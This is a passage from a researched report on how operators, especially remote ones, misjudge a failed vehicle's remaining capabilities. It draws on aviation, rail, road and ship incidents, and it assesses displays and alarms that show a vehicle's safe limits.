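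Crash reports leave out operators whose mistaken beliefs didn't lead to a crash. A pilot might badly overestimate the remaining battery time but land before the battery runs out, or wrongly think the engine is failing and return to base. The reports therefore can't show how often operators hold false beliefs or how often those beliefs lead to accidents. This section also covers only accidents in which the crew's judgement of the aircraft mattered, so they are not a random sample of crashes.

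Another difficulty is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome, as investigators do, to think it was easier to predict than it was. The board president in the December 2014 case conceded that the pilot "could not have foreseen the delay" in loading the software, but still listed the decision to leave the landing gear up as one of two factors that substantially contributed to the crash. If the receiving crew had been ready, the same decision might have drawn no criticism.

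Not all of that criticism depends on hindsight. The pilot knew that the voltage was lower than expected and that nobody could monitor it once the link was off, and both were reasons to lower the gear early. But the extra drag would have slowed the aircraft, as it did in 2023, and neither the checklist nor the squadron's guidance called for lowering the gear in that situation.

The problem is worse when a crew has only seconds. On 1 March 2023, an electrical short left an MQ-9 pilot without engine readings or the normal signs of a stall while the aircraft was very close to the ground. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released*, only an immediate recovery at maximum power would have had a chance of saving the aircraft. The board named the pilot's delay as part of the cause. The pilot had to recognize the stall without the usual signs, so the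 need for maximum power was less obvious then than it is to someone who already knows the aircraft was stalling.

The simulator tests after the February 2024 crash are good evidence that the aircraft could recover within 18 seconds. They are much weaker evidence for the board's view that the pilot should have needed less than 18 seconds to analyse the problem and respond, because a simulator pilot who already knows about the throttle does not have to diagnose anything.

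### Two airliners

Crews aboard an aircraft can also miss a change in what it can safely do. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. The aircraft displayed a short message about the mode change but not about the inconsistent airspeed readings that caused it. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

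The stall warning may have made the situation more confusing. It stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the system to treat as valid, so the wrong response could silence it. It could then start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72, was circling in icing conditions on 31 October 1994 when ice built up on the wings behind the de-icing strips. When the crew retracted the flaps, the wings met the air at a steeper angle and the airflow over part of one wing separated. The ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, moved sharply without a command, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled out of control and crashed, killing all 68 people aboard. The crew had no display showing that the range of conditions in which the aircraft could fly safely had narrowed. Although they were aboard, they could feel little of the change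 because the autopilot had kept the aircraft steady.

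## Incidents on roads, on railways and at sea

Records of road, rail and sea accidents are rarely as full as those of the drone crashes, and many of the published accidents involve vehicles in good working order. An incident is direct evidence only if a remote operator misjudged what a failed vehicle could still do. It is a close analogue if a driver or crew member misjudged the failed vehicle, or if a remote operator misjudged how a working vehicle would respond, and background otherwise.

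### Robotaxis under remote control

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026. A remote operator was driving in five of them, by the count in Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a newsletter article on the regulator's data. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three of the five:

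| Date and city | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car left a dead-end road for a grassy slope and hit a tree stump | 2 mph |

None of these accounts mentions a broken component. According to Tesla's narrative, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car in Houston had stopped at the dead end and needed help to get out. The car ended up on the slope, and the operator "continued to recover the vehicle" until it hit the stump, which Tesla describes as hidden. A car at 2 mph can stop in well under a metre, so the operator probably had trouble seeing the stump or steering on the grass, not braking.

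The crashes are therefore background, but they show that remote operators can misjudge a working car's path or surroundings even at low speed. Having someone in the car doesn't necessarily prevent such crashes, since both Austin cars had a safety monitor aboard, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. In its report on the fifth, Tesla doesn't explain why the operator was needed. An undetected fault could also leave a car stuck.

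Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but these reports, like those on drones, leave out interventions that went well. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Waymo has no remote drivers, so one would expect none in its reports, and the finding provides little evidence about whether an operator's bad advice has ever contributed to a crash.

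The reports can also leave an operator's role unclear. Two of Tesla's five reports did not list a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written narratives show who was driving, and Tesla kept its narratives confidential until May 2026. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

### What trainee remote drivers get wrong

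Better evidence on how people misjudge a car from a distance comes from Vay, a company whose staff drive rental cars remotely. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 of its remote drivers as they built up experience in Las Vegas. They covered 14,292 kilometres in dry weather and daylight on streets with limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver sat in the car and took over 183 times because of something the remote driver had done or failed to do:

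| Reason the safety driver took over | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% |
| Was leaving the lane | 41 | 22% |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 35 | 19% |
| Handled a light that was changing to red badly | 14 | 8% |
| Other | 24 | 13% |

The most relevant incidents in *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) are 35 cases of late braking. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience accounted for 27 of them. In 25 of those 27, the driver had seen the stop sign or traffic light and called it out, but still didn't brake adequately. These drivers misjudged how the car would slow down, or at least how hard they were pressing the pedal. Hans and Adamy suspect that the drivers lacked the physical sensation of braking, which the remote driving desk partly replaces with figures and graphics on a screen.

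Drivers could also make the opposite mistake. In a separate set of drives, in which 20 drivers covered 2,644 kilometres, Hans and Adamy examined 558 occasions on which a driver braked harder than 2.5 m/s². Some of these drivers had started braking too late, but others braked more than the situation required, often before a junction. When the researchers surveyed 19 of Vay's drivers, 11 said braking was a challenge. One described difficulty "figuring out the braking pressure" while trying to stop gently.

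Steering errors clustered at low speeds. In 23 cases the car was leaving its lane during a turn at less than 12 mph, and 21 of them involved novices, the drivers below the 200-kilometre mark. Novices had one such case every 197 kilometres, compared with one every 5,080 kilometres for the other drivers. Hans and Adamy suggest delay, missing physical feedback and distorted spatial perception as possible reasons.

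Interventions became much rarer over a driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the group, because all 25 drivers contributed to the data below 200 kilometres but only 16 to the data above 500. If the weaker drivers left early, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference in turning errors is very large.

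Hans and Adamy excluded interventions caused by technical failures, so their work is only a close analogue of driving after a failure. It suggests that drivers need hundreds of kilometres of remote driving to learn how one car responds when it is working properly. A brake failure would immediately make some of what they learned wrong. More experienced drivers said they line up an on-screen box showing the stopping distance with the stop line. If the software calculates the box for fully working brakes, a driver who follows it in a car with weak brakes will overshoot the line.

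The interventions are a poor measure of danger because the safety drivers acted on their own judgement, and Hans and Adamy can't say how many of the mistakes would have ended in a crash. They classed only two of the 183 cases as having a significant chance of damaging the car. Hans also works in Vay's operational safety department.

### A runaway under remote control in Tasmania

The clearest case on land is a cement train that ran away from Railton, Tasmania, on 21 September 2018 and derailed 20 kilometres away in Devonport. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the accident in *Runaway and derailment of TasRail freight train no. 604* (2022). Nobody was aboard the train. The driver was controlling it from a loading platform with a portable transmitter, which sent commands by radio to a receiver on the locomotive.

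After filling 14 of the 16 wagons, the driver overshot the next stopping mark by about 20 centimetres and switched the controls from forward to reverse. The receiver briefly applied the emergency brakes and stopped obeying commands. It then released the brakes, applied and released them twice more, and left them off on a downhill track. The driver knew that something had gone wrong, but did not know that the brakes were off:

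| What the driver noticed | What the driver thought | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| The train did not reverse, and the screen showed "Connecting" | The radio link had failed, or the controls had a fault that a reset would clear | Tried to reset the equipment, then set off towards the locomotive to restart it |
| The train began to move | The wagons were closing up against a stationary locomotive | Watched for a moment |
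| The train kept moving | The transmitter could still make it brake | Ordered full braking, switched the transmitter off, tilted it and removed its battery |
| The train left the loading area | An automatic safety function would stop it | Walked down to see where it would stop |

The second belief followed from the first. The transmitter was set to apply the locomotive's brake, and with that brake on, the locomotive would have held still while the slack between the wagons closed up. The driver inferred the state of the brakes from the position of the controls, but the receiver was no longer responding to them.

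Several seemingly independent ways of stopping the train relied on the same receiver, so one failure disabled them all. Tilting the transmitter should have triggered the brakes, as should removing its battery, because the receiver was designed to brake when it lost the radio signal. The safety function that the driver was counting on, which checks that a driver is still alert, should also have triggered them.

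The driver phoned network control once the train had rolled out of sight. An officer answered 83 seconds after the train had started to move. Staff set the points to send the train into a dead-end siding, away from several level crossings and the town. The train reached 87.5 km/h and crashed through the end of the siding about 23 minutes after it had rolled away. Two pedestrians had minor injuries from fence debris.

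This is direct evidence that a remote operator can misjudge the braking left after a failure, even while standing close enough to watch the vehicle, but it does not show that the misjudgement caused the accident. The driver could not stop the train from outside once the receiver no longer responded, and the ATSB found that the driver's actions did not contribute in any reasonably foreseeable way. At most, the false beliefs delayed the phone call by just over a minute.

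### Misleading brakes and an earlier warning

Tests after the accident showed that the same equipment could mislead a driver about the brakes in other ways. Lowering the air pressure in a pipe running along the train applies the brakes, and raising it releases them. On this train, a reading of 500 kilopascals (kPa) normally meant that the brakes were off, and a lower reading meant that they were at least partly on.

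The rule fails if the pressure has first dropped to zero. When it rises again to 400 kPa, the valves respond to the rise and release the brakes, although 400 is still below 500. The ATSB found that this could happen to the locomotive's brakes after the radio link was lost, if the locomotive's separate brake was off at the time. The transmitter would show 400 kPa, and the driver would take this to mean that the brakes were on. The wagons' brakes could also release after an engine restart while the screen showed them as still applied, although the locomotive's own brake would normally have held the train.

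The pressure shown on the screen was correct in both cases. To work out what the brakes were doing, the driver would also have needed to know how the pressure had reached that value. During the runaway, however, the driver was looking at the "Connecting" message, not at a false brake reading.

Drivers had discovered that selecting the dynamic brake, which uses the locomotive's motors to slow the train, released the separate brake that held the locomotive still. A driver who selected the dynamic brake on a slope to gain braking could therefore set a parked train rolling. TasRail had already suspended use of the dynamic brake for another reason before the accident.

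Four months earlier, on 8 May 2018, another cement train had stopped at Caroline Creek and would not move. The driver told network control that the brake pressure kept building to about 300 kPa and then dropping. The driver thought the brakes would not release. The ATSB later concluded that the remote control equipment had probably been acting to release them, and that the locomotive's own brake system was keeping them on. That system would have released them once the pressure rose above 350 kPa, so the train, which seemed safely stuck, was about 50 kPa from having no brakes on the locomotive.

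About 28 minutes after the first alarm, one reset attempt succeeded for unclear reasons, and the train went on to Railton. The manufacturer later gave TasRail an explanation that the railway considered sufficient, and TasRail kept using the equipment. The equipment did not record its commands or faults, which made proper diagnosis difficult. A recorder would have added about 4% to the price of the two sets.

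TasRail's managers also misunderstood the equipment. The railway had used earlier versions for about 19 years without an accident attributable to them, and staff regarded the new version as a like-for-like replacement. But a driver could move the new version's small direction switch from forward to reverse almost instantly, which was not possible with the lever in the locomotive. The ATSB considers this rapid change the likely trigger of the runaway, though its tests never reproduced the full failure. The operating manual did not describe the safety function that the rapid change set off, so the driver had no reason to avoid switching quickly.

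### Ore trains in the Pilbara

Six weeks after the Tasmanian accident, on 5 November 2018, a loaded ore train ran away in the Pilbara with nobody at the controls. It was 2.86 kilometres long and weighed 42,500 tonnes. The railway deliberately derailed it, which destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track, according to the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022).

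The mining company BHP, which operated the train, explained soon afterwards that an electrically controlled brake had stopped it. The driver then got out to deal with the problem without first setting the emergency air brake, which the procedure required. After an hour the electric brake released automatically, and the train rolled away while the driver was still outside.

The ATSB found that unclear communication of a safety-critical action to drivers had contributed to the accident. This is consistent with the driver believing the electric brake would hold for as long as necessary, but doesn't prove it. If the driver did think so, the mistake would be much like a remote operator's, even though the driver was on the spot. It would resemble the one that led to the loss of an Air Force Reaper in 2023, when a crew lost control because a battery ran out. In both cases the vehicle seemed stable,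 but its operators had limited time to act before it stopped being stable.

In May 2024 one of Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains ran into stationary wagons near Karratha. Press reports described an obstacle on the track, not controllers misjudging the train's brakes, so the accident is only background here.

### Drone boats and drifting ships

There is less public evidence from uncrewed vessels. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy trials of drone boats. In one, off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water.

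Reuters' sources blamed a combination of software failures and human error. In the towing accident, people may have underestimated what the boat could still do, since a crew that takes a boat in tow presumably doesn't expect it to drive off under its own power. The accident would be direct evidence of a remote operator's mistaken belief if somebody ashore had also assumed that the engines were inactive, but without an account of what the operators believed, it is only background.

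Ships that hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters can also lose it suddenly. In September 2012 the diving support vessel *Bibby Topaz* drifted off its work site in the North Sea after its positioning system failed, and the line that supplied one of its divers with breathing gas snapped. The crew took manual control of the thrusters and brought the ship back, and the diver survived. The accident is only background to the subject of mistaken beliefs, since the crew could see that the ship was drifting, but the loss of a single thruster in light winds would be harder to notice.

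## Displays that show what the vehicle can still do

A ship that loses a thruster in a light wind still holds its position, so the crew may notice nothing. A display could show them how much stronger the wind can get before the ship starts to drift. Mobility Engineering's *Enhanced Aircraft State Display for Improved Situation Awareness of Flight Envelope Limitations* (2016) proposes the same kind of display for aircraft, to show pilots their new limits and how close they are to them after an engine or control surface fails. Remote operators probably need such a display even more, because they can't feel how the vehicle is moving. However, most of the evidence comes from cockpits and ships' bridges, and the available studies of remote road operation largely leave out vehicle faults.

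### The broken part and the lost motion

Accurate readings from individual components can mislead operators. *DP Event Bulletin 01/23* (2023), from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), includes an anonymous report about a cable-laying ship that used computer-controlled thrusters to hold its position. The ship had two generators on the same electrical supply. One was at full load, and the other had a negative load, meaning it was drawing power instead of supplying it. The operator assumed that the overloaded generator was at fault and stopped it, but that was the healthy one. The ship lost all power, drifted and struck the foundation of a wind turbine.

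IMCA's *Worst case failure preparedness* (2025) describes a drilling ship that drifted off position because its six thrusters had stopped receiving commands from the positioning system. It calls the thrusters "available, but unresponsive". A panel with a green light for each available thruster would have been accurate but would not have helped the crew, who needed to know whether the ship would move on command.

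Designers can show a vehicle's remaining manoeuvrability in several ways:

| Display | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit markings | The highest or lowest safe value, marked on an instrument such as the speed scale | Each scale shows one quantity, but the limits depend on each other |
| Predicted path | A line showing where the vehicle will go if nobody changes the command | It covers one command only, and it is wrong if the software's model of the vehicle is wrong |
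| Reachable area | Every place the vehicle can still get to | A sharp edge looks more certain than it is |
| Energy countdown | The time or distance left before a battery or tank is empty | The answer changes with the weather and the equipment in use |
| Next-failure warning | An alarm when the vehicle could not cope with one more failure | Nothing has gone wrong yet, so operators may ignore it |

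Showing operators the area a vehicle can still reach can prevent mistakes that a single range figure can cause. The example drone with ten minutes of charge can fly 9 km in still air, so its reachable area is a circle with a radius of 9 km. A wind of 10 m/s would shift that circle 6 km downwind, because it would carry the drone that far in ten minutes. An operator who knows only the 9 km figure might choose a landing site 5 km upwind, but the drone can now fly only 3 km in that direction. Cockpit designers have drawn similar areas for airliners. *Supplementing haptic feedback through the visual display of flight envelope boundaries* (de Rooij, 2019) includes a design for a map display that marks the space an aircraft can still reach.

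For a car, the same kind of display would show a fan of possible paths. At walking pace, a car with no faults and a turning radius of 5 metres can move about 7 metres to either side within 10 metres of driving. If a fault prevents its front wheels from turning more than 10°, it can move only 3 metres. The operator would see the fan narrow without having to know about steering motors.

An energy countdown has to show what will stop working when it reaches zero. The crew that lost an Air Force Reaper in 2023 confused the time left on the satellite link with the time the aircraft could stay in the air. Two labelled clocks might have prevented this, provided that the software could detect that the alternator was still working. A countdown can also be too precise. In the December 2014 accident, the aircraft flew for 67 minutes on batteries that nominally lasted an hour, so a clock counting down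 from 60:00 would have been seven minutes out. An estimate of "50 to 70 minutes" would have included the actual time.

### NASA's test with airline crews

In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues showed airline pilots limit markings. Their software estimated the aircraft's lift and drag from sensor data and used those estimates to calculate its safe envelope, which took about two seconds on a laptop. Existing airliner displays take their speed limits from a stored table based on the flap setting, so the limits don't change when ice forms or a control surface sticks.

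The researchers added the calculated limits to the primary flight display, the main instrument screen in front of each pilot:

| Scale | Amber or yellow marking | Red marking |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Too slow to bank 35° without stalling, or too fast for the next flap setting | Stall or overspeed |
| Bank angle | 35°, the usual maximum for an airliner | The aircraft would stall if it banked this far at its present speed |
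| Vertical speed | The aircraft would gain speed even at idle thrust, or lose it even at full thrust | The aircraft could not get back to steady flight within five seconds |

The markings included a safety margin. The stall limit, for example, was set for a wing angle 2° below the angle at which the wing would stall. The vertical speed limits were new to the pilots, while the other limits changed markings they already knew.

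Showing the envelope on separate scales loses information about how the limits depend on each other. The airspeed limits are correct only for the present angle of climb, and the climb limits only for the present speed. If a pilot speeds up and climbs at the same time, both sets of limits move.

Twenty pilots from three airlines, with an average of 14,700 flight hours, flew as ten two-person crews in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each crew flew difficult approaches to Memphis with conventional displays and with the new ones, and half used the new displays first. Besides marking the limits, the new displays showed the aircraft's predicted path for the next five minutes and warned the crew if that path would leave the safe envelope, with an advisory 45 seconds ahead and a caution 10 seconds ahead. The experiment therefore can't show how much of any improvement came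 from the limit markings alone.

Two of the approaches involved a change in what the aircraft could do. In the first, more ice had built up on the wings than the heating system could remove, and the crews had to slow to 210 knots during a turn and later to 170 knots. With the conventional displays, six of the ten crews unknowingly went past the calculated safe limit, although they had not necessarily stalled, because the limit includes a safety margin. With the new displays, crews stayed further from a stall on average. This difference was statistically significant, though ten crews is a small group. They also extended the flaps at higher speeds, which gave the wings more lift sooner.

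All the crews saw a message about ice on the wings, whichever displays they were using. Since they all knew the cause, the improvement came from showing them more about its effects, which is good evidence for the basic design idea.

The results for the other fault were less clear. The stabiliser was 8° out of position and pushed the nose up, so the elevators had to work close to their limit to hold it down. Air traffic control then told the crew to abandon the landing, and the extra thrust and steep climb could have pushed the nose up further than the elevators could correct. With the new displays, six crews kept the elevators further from their limit than before, three let them get closer, and one hardly changed. If the displays had no effect, at least six of the other nine crews would still improve by chance about a quarter of the time. Crews did climb less steeply on average with the new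 displays, which was safer.

Staying within the markings did not always protect the aircraft, because the elevators sometimes reached their safety limit while the speed and climb rate were still within theirs. Lombaerts and colleagues suggest this happened because they had calculated the limits for steady flight, but a crew abandoning a landing changes speed, thrust and climb together. Errors in the estimated aerodynamics may also have contributed. A remote operator could have the same problem if a display showed the limits for a steady turn while the vehicle was swerving.

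Only a few pilots understood why their top speed had dropped. Others were puzzled, and one crew thought the limits were a software error. The researchers had left the faults unexplained beforehand to see whether the display was intuitive. Pilots are taught that ice raises the stall speed, but a stabiliser fault that lowers the top speed is probably less familiar. Printing the reason beside the limit, such as "maximum speed reduced: stabiliser", might have helped, because a correct limit doesn't make operators safer if they don't believe it.

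The pilots ranked the airspeed marking as most useful, bank angle second and vertical speed last. This is a reason to add fewer markings, since each one takes up space and attention. The MQ-9 crew in the Seychelles had a correct message about the landing gear in front of them until the crash, and none of them acted on it.

de Rooij found a similar difference between what pilots liked and what clearly helped them. Fifteen Airbus pilots and a simulator instructor flew approaches with a control stick that gave them force cues near the aircraft's limits. Adding limits for airspeed, load, wing angle and bank to the main display slightly reduced the time they spent outside the envelope, but the measurements showed no clear improvement overall. The pilots still preferred the new display and said it helped them understand the stick. de Rooij recommends removing the indications that they didn't use.

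Neither experiment involved remote operators. The NASA simulator moved, so its crews had physical cues that a pilot in a ground station would lack. Without those cues, a remote pilot could find limit markings more valuable, but could also find it harder to notice when a marking is wrong.

### Warning ships about the next failure

Ships have used next-failure warnings for many years. A ship with dynamic positioning uses computer-controlled thrusters to stay in one place, for example beside an oil platform. Ships in equipment classes 2 and 3 carry redundant machinery, so that no single failure of the kinds their class covers should make them lose position. This only works if the remaining machinery can hold the ship in place against the weather.

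A capability plot helps the operator judge what the ship can still do. It usually draws a closed curve around the ship, and the distance to the curve in each direction represents the strongest wind from that direction that the ship could withstand. Hurlen, Skjerve and Bye (2019), in *Sensemaking in high-risk situations*, describe a live version that works out the worst single failure and shows how well the ship could then hold its position in the present weather.

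With both of its 100-kilonewton side thrusters, the example ship can hold its position in a side wind of about 18 m/s, but with one it can do so only up to about 13 m/s. In a side wind of 15 m/s the ship would seem steady, but the plot would show that the wind was too strong for one thruster. The operator could stop work and move away, or turn the bow towards the wind so that the wind pushed on a much smaller area.

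Consequence analysis makes the same check automatically. According to IMCA's *DP Consequence Analysis* (2022), International Maritime Organization guidelines call for the positioning system to check continuously whether the ship would stay in place after its worst-case failure, and to raise an alarm if not. In the 15 m/s wind, the example ship would get this alarm even with nothing broken. For work that takes a long time to stop safely, the software should also simulate the thrust and power that would remain after the failure as the weather changes. IMCA adds that the software should allow for reserves that last only a limited time, such as batteries.

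The alarm has a built-in delay. The software uses average thrust and filters out brief peaks, and many systems then sound the alarm only if the problem lasts. DNV, a company that certifies ships, recommends a wait of three minutes. The delay prevents an alarm for every gust, but some ships have lost their position in a run of large waves before the alarm sounded. Operators also have to switch the function on in some systems, and the manufacturer has to set it up for each ship's worst-case failure.

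For these reasons, IMCA (2023) advises crews to stay within the weather limits for the ship's current configuration rather than wait for the alarm. For example, one ship in the 2023 bulletin was digging a trench at a wind farm when a short circuit disabled three of its five thrusters. The other two kept it in place because conditions were mild enough.

Degraded machinery is harder for the analysis to handle. Another ship in the bulletin had two separate groups of generators and thrusters, either of which should have been able to hold the ship in position alone. One group had a thruster that could no longer turn to change the direction of its thrust, and a generator that the crew could use only in an emergency, at no more than half power. The other had a bow thruster that responded sluggishly. Nothing had failed completely, but IMCA concluded that the ship could no longer tolerate a single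 fault. The crew and the staff ashore knew about the defects, and the ship kept working near fixed structures.

If the software had treated those thrusters and that generator as fully effective, it would have overestimated what either group could do alone, and the alarm would have come too late or not at all. IMCA says crews should lower their power and thrust limits when a group can't deliver its full power.

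### Alarms that crews ignore

There is little evidence on how well crews use these tools in ordinary work. Hurlen and colleagues observed simulator training, interviewed operators and instructors, and drew on discussions among about 100 captains. Operators said the most important things to watch were the ship's position and the state of its sensors, thrusters and power supply. They relied on the capability plot in some situations. One operator said people don't use information unless it is already on the screen, so crews may not see the plot in an emergency if they have to open it from a menu.

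IMCA's reports describe several crews who carried on despite signs that their ship was close to its limits. *DP Event Bulletin 02-24* (2024) describes a supply ship that was using up to 70% of its power to stay beside a pipelaying ship, whose thrusters were pushing water against it. The supply ship's captain complained that it was using too much thrust, and the pipelaying ship's bridge crew promised to try to reduce the flow. Fifteen minutes later the supply ship lost a thruster. In general, if a ship with two equal groups of machinery is using 70% of its total power and loses one group, the other would have to deliver 140% of its capacity to hold the ship.

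IMCA's *Lack of planning and situational awareness* describes a ship on which a power-limitation alarm was active for 11 minutes without the operator or the engineer reacting. IMCA's *Case Study* describes another ship, whose crew was working in conditions it could not withstand after losing one thruster, in a place where it would drift towards the platform. When a thruster failed, the operator switched it back on beside the platform, although the ship's guidelines required moving to a safe position first.

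Like the drone crash reports, these cases can't show how often operators ignore a warning, but the industry is worried about this. In IMCA's training drill *Consequence analysis Class DP2 & DP3* (2025), crews discuss whether an operator should be "ignoring and cancelling the alarm".

Some alarms are easy to ignore because they are so common. On 7 June 2019, the supply ship *Sjoborg* was unloading beside the Statfjord A oil platform in the North Sea when a network fault set off a protective mode that limited every thruster to 10–15% of its maximum power. The Norwegian petroleum safety regulator's investigation, *Gransking av kollisjon mellom forsyningsfartøyet Sjoborg og Statfjord A* (Petroleumstilsynet, 2019), found that more than 20 positioning alarms had come in over about 45 minutes. The crew acknowledged the alarms, but they returned. The supplier had reportedly blamed some frequent alarms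 on electrical noise from a new battery installation, and the crew considered them normal.

At 01:49 the crew instructed the positioning system to move the ship six metres forward so that the crane could reach more cargo. Two of the three bow thrusters then stopped, and the wind pushed the ship into the platform. The collision damaged a lifeboat station, and helicopters evacuated 218 of the 276 people on board the platform. Riviera's *Energy companies respond to vessel incidents and DP failures* reports 116 "prediction alarms" on what appears to be the same ship between 18 May and the day of the collision.

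A line reading "available thrust: 15%" might have been more informative to the crew than another alarm they had already seen many times. But the display would have needed correct information from the ship's systems. Petroleumstilsynet found that one critical alarm never reached the crew because of a technical fault and a programming error, and could not establish whether that alarm would have changed the outcome. A display that relied on the same software could have kept showing 100% available thrust.

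Nepal and Gudmestad surveyed 40 positioning operators and three instructors for *Alarm Handling Onboard Vessels Operating in DP Mode*. They found that one deviation could set off alarms in every connected system, which wore operators out and made the original problem harder to find. About 62% of participants said they couldn't practically prioritize the alarms that mattered for critical work, while 25% said they could.

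Acknowledging an alarm can also remove the only sign that something is wrong. An instructor told Hurlen and colleagues about operators who acknowledged an alert that the positioning system's model had failed and that they had to take manual control. The alert disappeared, the rest of the display looked normal, and they carried on as if the system were working while the ship drifted. A better design would let the operator silence the sound but would keep showing that the capability was lost until it came back. All of these operators were working on board or training to, and had at least some chance of seeing the drift through a window.

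### Lost brakes on trains

Train drivers usually judge their brakes from air-pressure gauges. These show whether the brakes have received a command to apply or release, but not how hard the whole train will brake. If staff cut off the air supply to a faulty brake on one wagon, the gauges in the locomotive can look the same as before. In the Tasmanian tests, even a correct pressure reading could suggest that the brakes were on when they were off.

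On freight trains with electronically controlled brakes, a screen in the cab can show the percentage of vehicles whose brakes are working. This is closer to what the driver needs, but it doesn't give the stopping distance, which is much longer on a descent than on level track for the same percentage.

The European Train Control System, a signalling system that also supervises a train's speed, does show speeds and distances. On many trains, its computer calculates when braking must start from a braking percentage that the driver enters before departure. If staff later isolate some of the brakes and nobody corrects the figure, the computer still calculates as if those brakes worked. Leaving aside the system's safety margins, the example train with a third of its braking lost would start braking about 210 metres too late on level track, while the screen appeared normal.

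Controllers may know even less than the driver. In the Tasmanian runaway, network control learned from the driver's phone call that the train was moving. A controller deciding where to send a damaged train needs to know its new stopping distance on the gradients ahead, but has to work that out if the display gives only a fault code such as "brake isolated, wagon 9".

### What remote operators of cars see

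Researchers have asked what a remote operator's screen should show, but remaining braking and steering ability has not been among the main options. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, collected 57 kinds of information from more than 60 existing interfaces. Nine experts with at least a year's experience in teleoperation rated each one as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Four rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving. Their average ratings for the period when the operator is helping or driving the car included these:

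| Information | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Predicted path of the car | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Steering angle | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Overall system status | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Traction | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Tyre pressure | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The 57 items didn't include the car's remaining braking strength or its tightest possible turn. An "overall system status" could include a weak brake, but a single symbol wouldn't show how much longer the car would take to stop. The experts rated information for permanent display, and Wolf and Diermeyer excluded temporary warnings, such as one for low tyre pressure. So the low rating for tyre pressure doesn't mean operators wouldn't want to know about a flat tyre.

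Wolf and Diermeyer then designed a screen for remote assistance, using only items with an average rating of at least 1. This kept the screen simpler but removed traction and tyre pressure, which are among the few items that describe the car's physical condition. A compromise would be to show such items only when they stop being normal, as long as the car can detect the change.

They also tested whether showing less information while the car was driving itself would help. Thirty-six people, most of them young drivers and not remote operators, clicked through photographs of a street to guide a car. Their average time fell from 77 seconds with the fuller display to 65 seconds with the reduced one, which they rated as easier to use. But everyone used the fuller display first and then repeated the same scene with the reduced one, so at least some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.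 They also misplaced slightly more clicks with the reduced display, 14 compared with 10.

Showing the planned path before the car moves could let an operator catch a mistake. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), the operator sees camera images, a model of the surroundings, information about the vehicle's state and the planner's constraints. The operator changes the constraints, and the car plans a new path for the operator to approve. If the planner accounted for a steering fault, the proposed path would turn more widely, and the operator would see the effect directly. If it didn't, the path on the screen would be too tight, like the predicted path Hoffmann and Diermeyer warned about.

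Researchers can also leave out vehicle faults earlier, when they choose which situations to design for. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 safety experts at an exhibition centre in Birmingham, England, and compiled 105 situations in which a driverless shuttle might need help. They grouped these by cause: animals, objects, other road users, and instructions from the site's own staff. They had no category for faults in the shuttle. The interviews focused on the road and its surroundings, so the list is little evidence of how often shuttles break down, but a screen designed around it could easily omit the condition of the brakes.

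Some information might not need a screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues had 18 people monitor simulated cars and drones while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where other vehicles were approaching from. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone and did not report a greater workload. A similar vest or a vibrating seat might let a remote operator feel some of what a driver feels when a brake drags. This experiment doesn't show that it would, since the vehicles had no faults and participants rated their own awareness.

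An experiment on alerts gives more reason for caution. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor fleets of three to nine cars remotely, on video, and to call for help when a car was stuck. Each video had a coloured border that normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds, meaning it had stopped but would probably move again. A timer showed how long the car had been stationary, and a text message explained why it had stopped.

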